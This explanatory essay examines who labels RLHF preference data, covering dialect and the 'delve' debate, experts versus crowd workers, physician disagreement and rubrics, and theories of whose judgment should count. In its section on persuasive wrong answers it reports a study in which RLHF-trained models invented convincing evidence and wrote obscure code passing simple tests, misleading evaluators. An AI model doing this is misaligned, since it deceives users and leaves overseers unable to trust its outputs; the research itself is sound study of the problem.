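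Guidelines can also lead labelers from varied backgrounds to apply the same standard. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, argues that developers tell labelers to put correctness and consistency first, and that labelers then enforce standard English even when they speak another variety at home. A Nigerian labeler, for example, might mark down an answer written the way people write in Lagos. Ugwuanyi does not test this with an experiment, but if the argument is right, a labeler's background could have no effect on the data, or even the opposite of the expected effect.

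The public data fits Ugwuanyi's account. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) counted spellings and words that distinguish American English in 21 public post-training datasets. American forms made up 80.5% of the matches in preference data and 86.9% in safety preference data. Labelers in Nigeria, India or Bangladesh would mostly have learned British spelling at school, so the text doesn't seem to follow their habits. That may just be because models write most of the answers, and labelers can favor a spelling only if one of the answers uses it.

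The choice of answers also limits which values labelers can express. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the answers of 21 leading models varied much less than the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries. If both drafts of an answer rest on the same moral assumption, a labeler who rejects it can't show that by choosing between them. Recruiting a wider range of labelers would change little until the developer also gave them more varied answers to compare.

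Prompts also limit how much labelers' values can shape a model. OpenAI's contractors tagged about 1% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model as requests for a moral judgment and about 8% as requests for an opinion. Values can come up in other requests, such as for a story or a letter to a landlord, but most comparisons in that project probably gave labelers little chance to express a moral view. InstructGPT's reward models were also only slightly less accurate at predicting the preferences of labelers they hadn't trained on, which suggests that individual quirks mattered little, though this result can't reveal a leaning that the whole team shared.

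### Matters of fact, taste and value

A narrow pool causes different problems depending on what the labelers are judging. Some comparisons have a factually correct answer, such as whether a landlord has fourteen days to return a deposit. If 60% of labelers choose the correct answer, training can enlarge that majority until the assistant gives the correct answer 98% of the time. But if most of the pool shares a misconception, the same process makes the assistant wrong almost every time. A developer can find that error by looking up the law, and fixing it requires people who know the law, whatever their age or nationality.

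Matters of taste, such as whether a letter should be blunt, have no such check, but users usually notice a style they dislike and can ask for another. The contractors' taste therefore mostly sets the model's default style, which still matters because many people never change it.

Values are harder to deal with. Labelers may disagree for good reasons about whether it is wrong to help a tenant exaggerate the damage to a flat, and a user who gets a refusal doesn't learn that, say, 40% of the labelers would have helped. Giving the assistant different instructions may not change its answer either, if the developer has trained it to hold firm. Whether the pool of labelers affects such judgments is a separate question from whether the pool should be representative.

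A person who calls an answer toxic may have noticed an insult that others overlooked, may dislike its tone, or may apply a stricter standard of respect, and a single rating often mixes these reasons. Any of them could explain the differences between women and men in the study by Ali and colleagues. The experiments with group-specific training show that raters' backgrounds can affect a model's behaviour, but they are therefore weaker evidence that the model has learned a group's values.

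### The case of "delve"

The most popular evidence that labelers influence models concerns taste, specifically the use of the word "delve." ChatGPT used it far more than people usually do, and it soon became more common in scientists' writing. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) reports that the rate of "delves" in biomedical abstracts rose from 0.21 per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024.

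In April 2024 the *Guardian* journalist Alex Hern proposed that ChatGPT often used "delve" because African workers had trained the models, and wrote that the word is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English. The idea spread along with a dispute over who may judge English. The investor Paul Graham posted that the word was a sign of ChatGPT's writing, and Nigerians replied that schools had taught them such words for formal use long before chatbots existed.

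Hern's explanation requires that "delve" is more common in the labelers' English and that the labelers passed it on to the model. They could have done so by writing example answers that contained the word or by choosing model-written answers that did, though only the choices would be preference data.

Evidence conflicts on how common "delve" is across varieties of English. Juzek and Ward searched corpora of national varieties for 21 words that ChatGPT overuses, and no variety stood out. But most of those corpora have only about a million words each, which is small for a word this rare. Chooi found "delve" five times in 400,782 words of written Nigerian English and 22 times in about seven million words of American English, a rate four times as high in Nigeria, though the five Nigerian uses could come from two or three writers. In a much larger collection of online news, Ugwuanyi found "delve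 into" most often in Asian countries such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, with Nigeria and Ghana lower in the ranking. News isn't business correspondence, so this doesn't directly contradict Hern. If the ranking includes articles from 2023 onwards, some of those uses may also have come from ChatGPT.

For their 2024 paper, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between two abstracts, one of which contained several of the overused words. Participants showed no significant preference overall, but they tended to reject abstracts that had "delve" in the first sentence. The word was already notorious by then, so the results are weak evidence of what labelers would have chosen in 2021.

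Their 2025 study had a better design. They compared Llama 3.2 before and after post-training and found hundreds of words that the post-trained version used more. For example, "nuanced" went from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, 90% of them in Africa, and showed them pairs of abstracts of equal length, one with many of these words and one with few. After dropping careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings, 52.4% of which favoured the abstract with more of the words.

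Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their statistics are less convincing. Their main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for repeated ratings, but the test they report from it compares 52.4% with zero instead of the 50% expected by chance. The model's standard error works out at about 1.6 points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which could easily be luck.

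If the preference is real, it is large enough to matter, because with the penalty weight of 0.1 used earlier, a lean of 52.4% would make the optimal assistant choose the wordier style 72% of the time. But the study can't link the preference to African or Asian English, because it had no comparison group from Britain or America. It also can't explain "delve", because the researchers removed every abstract containing the word in case participants recognised it.

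Chooi looked for the labelers' influence in the finished models. Meta probably used Scale AI for both Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and Scale AI closed its labeling platform in Nigeria between the two releases. If Nigerian labelers had shaped Llama 2's style, Llama 2 should resemble Nigerian English more than Llama 3.1 does. Chooi compared how often each model used every pair of adjacent words with how often Nigerian and American writers did. Before post-training, the two models were about equally close to each variety. Post-training moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 slightly away from it.

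The word pairs behind this result suggest a simpler explanation, a difference between formal and chatty writing. Llama 2 and the Nigerian texts had more of "of the", "it is" and "should be", while Llama 3.1 and the American texts had more of "it's a", "i was" and "and then". Chooi acknowledges that the two collections of texts may differ in subject and setting as well as country. He replies that a general drift towards formality would have affected both models. But Meta could have decided between releases to make its assistant sound friendlier. The comparison has only one model on each side, so it can't separate the effect of losing Nigerian labelers from the effect of anything else Meta changed.

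The counts of "delve" itself don't support Hern's explanation. After post-training, Llama 2 used the word seven times in about 224,000 words, and Llama 3.1, which probably had no Nigerian labelers, used it 12 times in about 244,000. Chooi says these numbers are too small to settle the matter.

Preference training may well contribute to the overuse of certain words, but nobody has shown that labelers' dialect is the reason. Juzek and Ward suggest two other possible reasons. Labelers who don't have time to check the content may treat impressive words as a sign of quality. The labelers who preferred copied summaries in 2019 seem to have treated familiar sentences the same way. Labelers are also mostly young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the models may have picked up a younger generation's English early.

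A researcher could test these explanations by giving the same pairs of abstracts to people in Lagos, Manila and Chicago, old and young, with and without a time limit. Detecting a difference as small as 2.4 points between any two groups would take about 6,800 independent ratings from each. Chooi goes further and proposes training identical models, each on the choices of people who speak a different variety of English, to show whether a difference in the labels also appears in the models' writing.

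## What experts and crowd workers each add

Developers hire expert labelers for their professional or academic knowledge. These experts can cost more than ten times as much as crowd workers, so developers need to know which comparisons that knowledge improves. A housing lawyer, for example, could tell whether a landlord really has fourteen days to return a tenant's deposit, while a crowd worker hired without any requirement to know the law would have to look it up or guess. But the lawyer has no obvious advantage in deciding whether an angry tenant should sound angry.

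The case for experts is strongest where most crowd workers would make the same mistake, because a majority vote can't correct it. The case is weaker for everyday requests. In a dataset where experts and crowd workers judged the same answers, two experts disagreed with each other about half the time.

### Both groups on the same answers

MultiPref is a preference dataset that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in 2024. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models, two crowd workers and two experts with graduate degrees in a relevant field judged each of the dataset's 10,461 comparisons. They could rate either answer as slightly or clearly better, or call a tie.

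*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the preference labels of experts and crowd workers. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of comparisons, so they often had no majority choice. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers agreed among themselves. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Across all comparisons, the share with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for settling split pairs.

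Jha takes the gap as evidence that it matters whom a developer hires. But two pairs of people from a single pool could differ almost as much by chance. Suppose all four raters are alike, and each chooses the better answer 65% of the time, the worse one 16% of the time and a tie 19% of the time. Two of them disagree on about 52% of comparisons. Where both pairs are unanimous, the share with opposite winners is

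$$\frac{2 \times 0.65^2 \times 0.16^2}{(0.65^2 + 0.16^2 + 0.19^2)^2} \approx 9.2\%$$

and the pairs give different labels 23% of the time. These figures nearly match Jha's, although the invented raters don't differ in expertise at all. A simple check would be to regroup the four real labels so that each pair contains one expert and one crowd worker. If the new pairs contradicted each other as often as the old ones, expertise would not explain the contradictions.

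Jha's second dataset also suggests that much of the gap is ordinary noise. On 246 sets of judgments from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, the researchers who built the test and the experts they recruited chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. MultiPref's experts and crowd workers did so at about the same rate, even though the MT-Bench comparison included no ordinary crowd workers.

Some evidence suggests a small real difference between experts' and crowd workers' preferences. Replacing experts' labels with crowd workers' changed the win rates of MultiPref's six models by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. If each model appeared in about 3,500 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce changes of about one point. Three language models that Jha used as judges also agreed with the crowd workers' majority four to seven points more often than with the experts'. Jha suggests that these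 models may have learned from crowd workers' preferences, but had no record of their training data to test this.

Experts and crowd workers ranked the six models in the same order, so a developer who only wanted a ranking would have gained nothing from the experts. This may not hold for longer lists: Jha estimates that if ten models were spread over the same range of win rates, there would be an 86% chance that switching groups would change the order of at least two models.

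Reward models learn from individual comparisons, and the groups' labels differ more on those than in a ranking. Jha expects the choice of group to affect reward models too, but didn't train any. *ResponseRank* trained reward models on MultiPref, but drew one of the four labels at random for each comparison, which mixes the groups. A direct test would train one reward model on the experts' labels and another on the crowd workers', then test both on questions with known answers. Published results of such a test are hard to find, so the claim that expert labels produce better reward models rests mostly on indirect evidence.

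### What a degree doesn't settle

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined why MultiPref's raters disagreed. The researchers read a sample of disputed comparisons and assigned each one or more causes. Length was a factor in 38% of them, while formatting and unclear prompts were each a factor in 20%. Errors in the answers were a factor in only 14%.

A graduate degree could help a labeler notice an error, but it doesn't determine how long an answer should be. If this sample is representative, most disputes in MultiPref were of a kind that hiring experts wouldn't resolve. The researchers may have undercounted errors, though, since they could have missed those that take specialist knowledge to see. They also didn't separate experts from crowd workers, so their results don't show whether the two groups disagreed about different things.

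Another 10% of the disputes were about how much an answer assumed its reader knew. In one, a user had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and asked what it was, and the two explanations differed in technical depth. A physicist might prefer the deeper one even if the user would understand only the simpler one. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) describes the opposite risk. A labeler without scientific training may like a summary because it is easy to follow, while a researcher sees that it simplifies the finding so much that it is false.

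Neither paper measures how far experts' taste differs from users'. MultiPref can't show this either, because its crowd workers judged answers to other people's prompts. A developer could find out by having the person who wrote each prompt and an expert in its subject judge the same two answers, and having a second expert check both for errors. When both answers are accurate, disagreements between the prompt's writer and the first expert would mostly reflect taste.

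### How many cheap votes match an expert

Suppose a crowd worker picks the right answer 75% of the time and an expert 90% of the time. If crowd workers make mistakes independently, as in the earlier error model for labelers and researchers, a majority vote of three is right 84% of the time and a vote of five is right 90% of the time. One expert's label is worth about five crowd workers' labels, so hiring the expert saves money only if that label costs less than about five times as much as a crowd worker's.

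If crowd workers earn $15 an hour, the median in the survey of American data workers described earlier, the break-even rate for an equally fast expert is $75 an hour. Some experts cost far more. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) offered $250 an hour to the specialists who labeled their test for reward models. For the price of one such label, a developer could buy 16 from crowd workers. If the workers' mistakes were really independent, a vote of 15 would be right 98% of the time, and hiring the specialist would be a waste of money.

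Now suppose the crowd workers share a misconception on 15% of comparisons, and each worker has a 20% chance of being right on those. They are right about 85% of the time on the rest, so their average accuracy is still 75%.

| Crowd workers voting | Right, if mistakes are independent | Right, if they share mistakes on 15% of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 81% |
| 5 | 90% | 83% |
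| 15 | 98% | 85% |

Voting removes only the scattered mistakes, so no number of these crowd workers can match the expert's 90% accuracy, and there is no longer a break-even price. A developer who needs that accuracy has to hire the expert or change how the crowd workers judge.

Shared mistakes make crowd workers agree more often. Two workers agree 62.5% of the time when their mistakes are independent and 73% of the time when they share some. A developer that chose between two such groups by inter-labeler agreement would therefore pick the one where voting is less effective at correcting mistakes.

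### Wrong answers that persuade

The 15% figure is invented, but labelers do make the same mistakes as one another. OpenAI's labelers in 2019 preferred copied summaries, and Anthropic's early labelers often liked answers with web links that didn't work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites other studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, sycophantic or wordy, and tests whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers more persuasive.

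In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and didn't tell people whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

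They ran the reading task with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots' answers.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | People's error rate | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward for similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
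| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three setups. After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the simple tests people tried. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setup, so the average increase doesn't come from a few gullible people.

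An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing, so majority voting lowers accuracy further. If people were equally likely to be wrong on every question and made their errors independently, a majority of five would have been right only 34% of the time.

The experiment doesn't show that the developer should have hired experts, because Wen and colleagues didn't compare people with different levels of skill, and the people they hired were already experienced readers and programmers. Time may have mattered more than expertise. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or 3,800 words, which take roughly 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the test's correct answers.

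Giving labelers more time may not fully protect the training, though. The reward model for similar arguments was trained on judgments from people with no time limit, and the model trained with it still became more persuasive when it was wrong. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model improved at the task and misled people much less often.

The programming result is less direct evidence about preference data because there weren't enough human judgments to train a reward model. The researchers instead rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests, which imitated how their evaluators checked code. All of the trained models were also small, with seven billion parameters. A stronger model might make fewer errors, but it might also argue for them more convincingly.

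### How often experts agree

Expertise limits some shared mistakes, but experts still often disagree. The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI published in 2025. Physicians wrote criteria for a good answer, and physicians also judged whether particular answers met them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

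Nearly every case had two physician judges, and a pair agreed about 78% of the time. But physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people marking that share at random would agree 65% of the time, so the chance-corrected agreement is about 0.37.

Borgohain and Mariathas also cite HealthBench's own analysis for a range of 55–75% agreement between physicians. That range is probably a different measure, macro F1, which they report as 0.57 to 0.73 across medical themes. Macro F1 measures how well one physician's labels match another's separately for "met" and "not met", then averages the two scores, so the rarer label counts as much as the common one.

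Replacing individual physicians would hardly have reduced disagreement. Differences in strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual judges lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 points. Physicians also didn't agree noticeably more when judging cases in their own specialty, but that result is weak because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had received.

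Missing information made more difference. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when a conversation left out context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. When the uncertainty came from medicine itself, they disagreed on 13.4%. A lawyer judging the tenant's two drafts would have a similar problem with missing information, since the legal deadline depends on where the tenant lives. Adding the location to the prompt might reduce disagreement more than finding a better lawyer would. Even so, these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

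Some of the disagreement between physicians may arise because individual physicians are inconsistent. No physician judged the same HealthBench case twice, but the paper cites a study in which pathologists looked again at borderline breast biopsies and repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Clearer instructions can help experts agree more often. In pilot rounds for Multimodal RewardBench, Yasunaga and colleagues told their specialists to look for serious omissions as well as errors, and to ignore debatable details. All three specialists then agreed on whether an answer was correct 75% of the time, up from 61%. Agreement between any two specialists rose from 74% to 83% on average. Under the error model, that would mean each specialist went from being right 85% of the time to 91%. Part of the gain may have come from making the question easier, because specialists who ignore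 debatable details have less to disagree about.

Discussion also helps. *EditScore* (2025), a paper on reward models for image editing, had experts in generative AI work in pairs to rank edited pictures and discuss their choices. Each pair's rankings matched the majority of the whole expert group more than 97% of the time. Hagendorff and Fabi, writing about the 95% agreement that OpenAI's researchers reached after discussing summaries, warn against reading too much into such agreement because people in groups tend to conform. The warning applies to any experts who talk before they label.

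### Specialists and the rubrics they write

In 2025 and 2026, researchers increasingly turned to specialists for work that crowd workers once did. Yasunaga and colleagues recruited people with college-level knowledge of 30 subjects, from business to medicine, through Surge AI, a labeling vendor. The specialists read answers that reached the correct final result and judged whether the reasoning was sound. For both the subject questions and the mathematics, the researchers discarded 40% of the examples because the reasoning was flawed.

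A program that compared only the final result with an answer key would have accepted all of those answers. This is some of the best evidence of what specialists add, but there was no comparison with crowd workers, who might have caught some of the flaws too. The work was also expensive. If each judgment took five minutes, three specialists at $250 an hour would cost $62.50 per answer. Some skilled work pays less, and the mathematician who wrote problems for Outlier earned $50 an hour.

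Recruiting experts can also take a long time, especially for a project that needs them in 30 subjects. A developer in a hurry may only be able to get labels from crowd workers.

One way to get more from an expert is to pay for a rubric instead of a verdict. In HealthBench, each rubric item consists of a criterion and a number of points, which can be negative, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. For the tenant's prompt, a lawyer might write:

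- asks where the tenant lives: +5
- states a legal deadline without knowing where the tenant lives: −8
- asks the landlord for an itemised bill: +4

Draft A, with its fourteen days, scores −8 and Draft B scores +4. A non-lawyer or a model can apply this rubric. At $250 an hour, a lawyer would cost $125 for the half hour spent writing it and about $21 for five minutes spent comparing two drafts. The rubric is therefore cheaper after about six comparisons, not counting the cost of applying it. Reinforcement learning can produce many answers to one prompt, so the saving could be large.

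This work has grown quickly. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, and it introduces a Chinese medical test with 75,000 criteria for 2,500 cases, 30 for each. Both tests evaluate finished models, so they don't show how much expert-written material goes into training. But Gehrmann notes that reward models that score answers against rubrics have also become popular.

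A rubric preserves the expert's judgment, including its weaknesses. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival medical test, objects that HealthBench's physicians chose and weighted criteria without clearly explaining why one ranked above another or linking them to graded medical evidence. *GAPS* instead generates criteria from clinical guidelines, which makes their source easier to check, although a guideline may not cover what the patient asked.

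Rubrics also leave some judgment to whoever applies them. The physicians who split on 22.5% of HealthBench's cases were deciding whether an answer met a written criterion. In the tenant's case, "asks for an itemised bill" is easy to apply, but "explains the tenant's rights clearly" would probably bring back much of the disagreement the rubric was meant to remove.

### When to pay for an expert

Evidence supports hiring experts when an answer can look right to an outsider and still be wrong, as with a flawed proof or a misleading account of a drug. The case for hiring them to judge tone, length and format is much weaker, since their preferences may not match users'. For those comparisons, a developer learns more by asking a larger and more varied group.

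Many factual questions fall between these extremes, because a careful person without a degree could answer them with enough time and the right tools. Hagendorff and Fabi recommend first checking that experts agree, then helping non-experts to match them. A developer can split a long text into short parts, or have a model explain technical terms or point out possible flaws for the labeler to check. Researchers call such methods sandwiching, because the model is more capable than the non-expert but less capable than the expert.

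*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built preference data using both people and models, gives some support for combining the two. Models guided by human-checked examples matched its gold labels more often than either people or models did alone. People also produced the gold labels, so the result shows that the combination can reproduce a human standard, but not that the standard was right.

A developer can also divide the work between the two groups. In the invented example, suppose it could identify in advance the 15% of comparisons on which crowd workers share a mistake. If it sent each of those to one expert and each of the rest to five crowd workers, it would get about 96% of the labels right, compared with 90% if the expert labeled everything. If an expert's label costs 17 times as much as a crowd worker's, dividing the work would cost an average of 6.8 times the price of a crowd label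 per comparison, instead of 17 times.

That 15% is hard to find because crowd workers who share a mistake can look confident and agree with each other. Having an expert judge a random sample of comparisons on which five crowd workers were unanimous is a better check than sending experts only the comparisons that split the crowd, which would miss many of the shared mistakes. Out of 200 unanimous comparisons, the expert in the example would disagree with the crowd on about 21 if the workers' mistakes were independent and about 39 if they shared mistakes on 15% of all comparisons. At $250 an hour and five minutes per comparison, the check would cost about $4,200.

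## Whose judgment ought to count

A housing lawyer can say whether the tenant's blunt letter cites the right deadline, but legal knowledge doesn't settle who should decide how blunt an assistant's letters are. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely make clear what they want labelers' judgments for. He describes three roles that labelers could have:

- Extension: labelers apply the researchers' judgment to cases that the researchers have no time to judge themselves. They should choose the answer they think the researchers would choose, and the researchers have no reason to keep a label they disagree with.
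- Evidence: labelers tell the developer something it doesn't know. This can be a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or it can be what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find an answer offensive. A researcher who disagrees with the labelers has a reason to reconsider.
- Authority: labelers decide the matter. The developer has to act on their choice even if it still thinks they are wrong, because of who they are rather than what they know.

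Taking a labeling job doesn't give anyone authority over a company. Coyne suggests that a group of labelers could have that authority if they were a random or representative sample of the population and the developer had agreed, at least implicitly, to follow their decisions. One objection is that the developer designs the task and employs the labelers, so they can't have power over the developer. Coyne replies that some independent agencies supervise the governments that created them. But the law usually protects such agencies, while a company can dismiss its labelers whenever it likes.

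The role affects how a developer should run the whole project. The example questions are adapted from Coyne's.

| Role | Choosing labelers | Wording the question | Checking labels | Combining labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the researchers do | "Which answer best fits company policy?" | Researchers' gold labels, or inter-labeler agreement | Majority choice, with dissent treated as noise |
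| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | "Given what you know, is this answer true?" | Inter-labeler agreement | Usually majority choice |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who are good at judging what others think | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Neither gold labels nor agreement | The share of labelers who chose each answer |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

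A developer that consults the public without gold labels or agreement rates still needs a way to catch people who click at random. Ghafouri and colleagues suggested repeating a few questions, which would catch them without penalising anyone for an unpopular opinion.

### The tenant's letter under each model

Suppose ten labelers compare the tenant's two drafts. Seven choose Draft A, the blunt one with the fourteen-day deadline, and three choose the softer Draft B. The researcher who wrote the guidelines prefers B.

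Under extension, seven labelers made a mistake. The researcher records B as the winner, adds an example to the guidelines, and may drop labelers who keep choosing letters like A.

If preference labels are treated as evidence, whose judgment should count depends on what the developer wants to find out. Ten people who don't know where the tenant lives can't establish the legal deadline, so the developer should ask a lawyer. But if those ten people resemble the assistant's users, their preferences are good evidence of what tenants want, and they give a researcher who expected most tenants to prefer B reason to reconsider.

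If the labelers' judgment has authority, A wins and the researcher has to accept that. But the labelers only have that authority if they represent the people the decision affects. Ten contractors who happened to be available don't, and ten people are probably too few in any case.

The models also produce different training data. If the developer records only the majority's choice, the reward model never learns that three labelers disagreed. Coyne recommends keeping the share of labelers who chose each option when labelers are evidence of a community's views, because the split is part of what the developer wants to know. But even if the reward model learns the split perfectly, reinforcement learning can still erase it by enlarging the majority.

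Coyne would divide the comparison into separate questions. People who know the law would check the deadline, and the developer would set the tone, perhaps after finding out what its customers like. He would treat labelers' judgments of offensiveness as evidence of community standards, and give labelers authority over political controversies. Someone would still have to decide whether a wrong deadline matters more than a better tone. Coyne admits that he hasn't settled this and suggests asking which of the three models should govern that decision too. He also notes that any system with a single reward already weighs such qualities against each other, whether or not anyone chose the weights.

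### Which roles a developer can combine

Coyne argues that labelers can't both have authority and extend the developer's judgment, because they have authority only if they represent the public independently of what the developer wants. A developer that wants labelers to extend its judgment hires people who agree with its researchers, trains them on worked examples and overrules them when they disagree. Each of these steps makes the labelers less independent.

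Under this argument, a developer can still make some decisions. Coyne accepts limits on labelers' discretion, and the developer can choose which qualities they judge. A company could ban help with weapons, for example, and let a representative panel decide how its assistant discusses abortion. But it couldn't then teach the panel the right answers about abortion. In practice, it can be hard to explain a question without influencing the panel, because an example may also hint at the answer the researcher wants.

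Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because labelers can't follow both the researchers' opinion and the truth when the two differ. Coyne makes an exception for researchers who want to follow the facts or the community's views. They should hire people who know those facts or views, rather than people who think like the researchers.

Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne takes an example from the philosopher David Estlund, who compares political representatives to juries. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the jurors were chosen at random.

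### Three faults in labeling projects

Coyne calls it self-defeat when parts of a project work against each other. A developer that wants to learn a community's standards defeats its own purpose if it removes labelers who disagree with its researchers, or if it recruits people who have experienced different kinds of harm and then averages away their differences.

Fragmentation is a form of self-defeat caused by unclear instructions. If the guidelines ask which answer is less harmful without specifying whose standard applies, one labeler may follow company policy, another their own conscience, and another what they think most people believe. The reward model then learns a mixture of all three. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why labelers often disagree, but he hasn't tested it. A developer could test it by having labelers compare the same pairs with and without a standard named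 in the question, then checking whether naming one raises agreement.

Misattribution occurs when a developer's public account of a project contradicts itself or doesn't match how the project worked. For example, a company may claim that the public chose its assistant's values when its own staff made the final decisions. Coyne considers this especially serious because the company can seem to pass on responsibility for harm while keeping control. He compares it to what the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham call "agency laundering".

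### How well the models fit InstructGPT and Anthropic's early work

Coyne takes InstructGPT as a case of extension. He quotes the researchers' statement that they are aligning the model to their own preferences, and he points to the entry test that favoured candidates who agreed with them. The test is good evidence for his reading, but the statement describes only one of the four influences that the paper lists, the first of which is the labelers. In their introduction, Ouyang and colleagues write that the model follows the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers", and that they aimed to make it act on users' intentions.

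A labeler who tries to work out what a user meant gives evidence about the user. This could fall under Coyne's exception, because the researchers wanted labelers to follow someone else's wishes. In that case, OpenAI would have had most reason to test how well candidates understood users, but it tested whether they agreed with its staff. Extension therefore describes how OpenAI chose and corrected its labelers better than the project's stated aim.

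Two of Coyne's criticisms of InstructGPT are weaker than he suggests. Researchers tested whether candidates could spot sensitive content by comparing the candidates' answers with the researchers' own. Extension requires this, but Coyne treats the test as a sign of the evidence model, which would conflict with extension. His criticism fits only the candidates' self-assessment of which groups they knew about. The guidelines also defined all three terms in the instruction to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which Coyne gives as an example of fragmentation. His fragmentation criticism applies better to borderline cases, where labelers had to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive.

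Coyne reads Anthropic's early project as a case of evidence, partly because its labelers could interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. In the sentence that describes this freedom, Bai and colleagues explain that they didn't try to define the terms because their goal was to evaluate training techniques. That explains why researchers might not mind much whose standard the labelers used, but it doesn't imply that the labelers knew better.

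Other details support Coyne. Anthropic chose labelers for the quality of their conversations and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". But its researchers compared the labels with their own choices and called the agreement poor, which treats their judgment as at least a rough standard. The researchers seem to have had no settled view of what the labels were for. This supports Coyne's classification less than it supports his complaint that developers leave the purpose of labels unclear.

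### The case for developers

Coyne argues that a developer has property rights in its assistant, a reputation to protect, and perhaps an interest in free speech. He thinks these interests give it a strong claim to decide the assistant's style and helpfulness, and a weaker claim on other matters. Users may dislike an assistant that sounds too cheerful, but the developer hasn't wronged them by choosing that tone without a vote.

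Another argument for leaving decisions with the developer is that someone should have to answer for the harm an assistant causes. If a company follows a panel's decisions, it can blame the panel, whose members may be anonymous and have no means of compensating anyone. The developer can also see risks that don't appear in a single comparison. A labeler who reads one persuasive political message can't tell what would happen if an assistant wrote a million of them, each for a different voter.

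The main objection is that this lets a small, unelected group decide what is good for everyone else. Coyne describes the risk as elitism and paternalism. A defender of the developer can reply that dissatisfied users can change their settings or choose another assistant. This works quite well for tone, but it doesn't help people affected by an assistant they didn't choose, such as someone whose job application it assesses. The accountability argument is also weaker than it seems, because a developer could take responsibility for a panel's decisions, just as a hospital is responsible for its patients even when it follows the advice of outside specialists.

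### The case for those who know

If a question has a right answer, the people most likely to know it should answer it. A public vote on a drug's safe dose would be dangerous, and a developer would be reckless to overrule a pharmacist without a medical reason. Experts disagree and make mistakes, but a developer can check their answers against evidence.

The people with relevant knowledge don't always have degrees. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a situation may understand it in ways that outsiders can't. Someone who has rented from a hostile landlord may predict how that landlord would react to a blunt letter better than a housing lawyer would. This is an argument for a diverse group of labelers rather than a representative one. If a harm affects 1% of the population, a representative sample of 100 people would include only one person who knows about it, while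 a developer looking for that knowledge could recruit twenty.

Expertise can't settle questions about values. A doctor can tell a patient how risky an operation is, but not how much risk the patient should be willing to take. Choosing the experts also involves judgment, and a developer could choose those who share its views. Coyne recommends dividing each comparison into separate questions, which would limit experts to the ones they know about, but somebody would still have to decide which ones those are.

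### The case for those affected

When reasonable people disagree on a question that no fact or shared standard settles, neither developers nor experts have a special claim to be right. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles that people widely consider fair instead of trying to find the true moral theory. People who dislike a result may still accept it if the process gave nobody an arbitrary advantage.

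An assistant affects people other than its customers. When a tenant uses one to write to a landlord, the landlord will have to read the letter, but he didn't write the prompt and probably won't label the drafts. If the labelers were a representative sample of the public, they would at least include some landlords.

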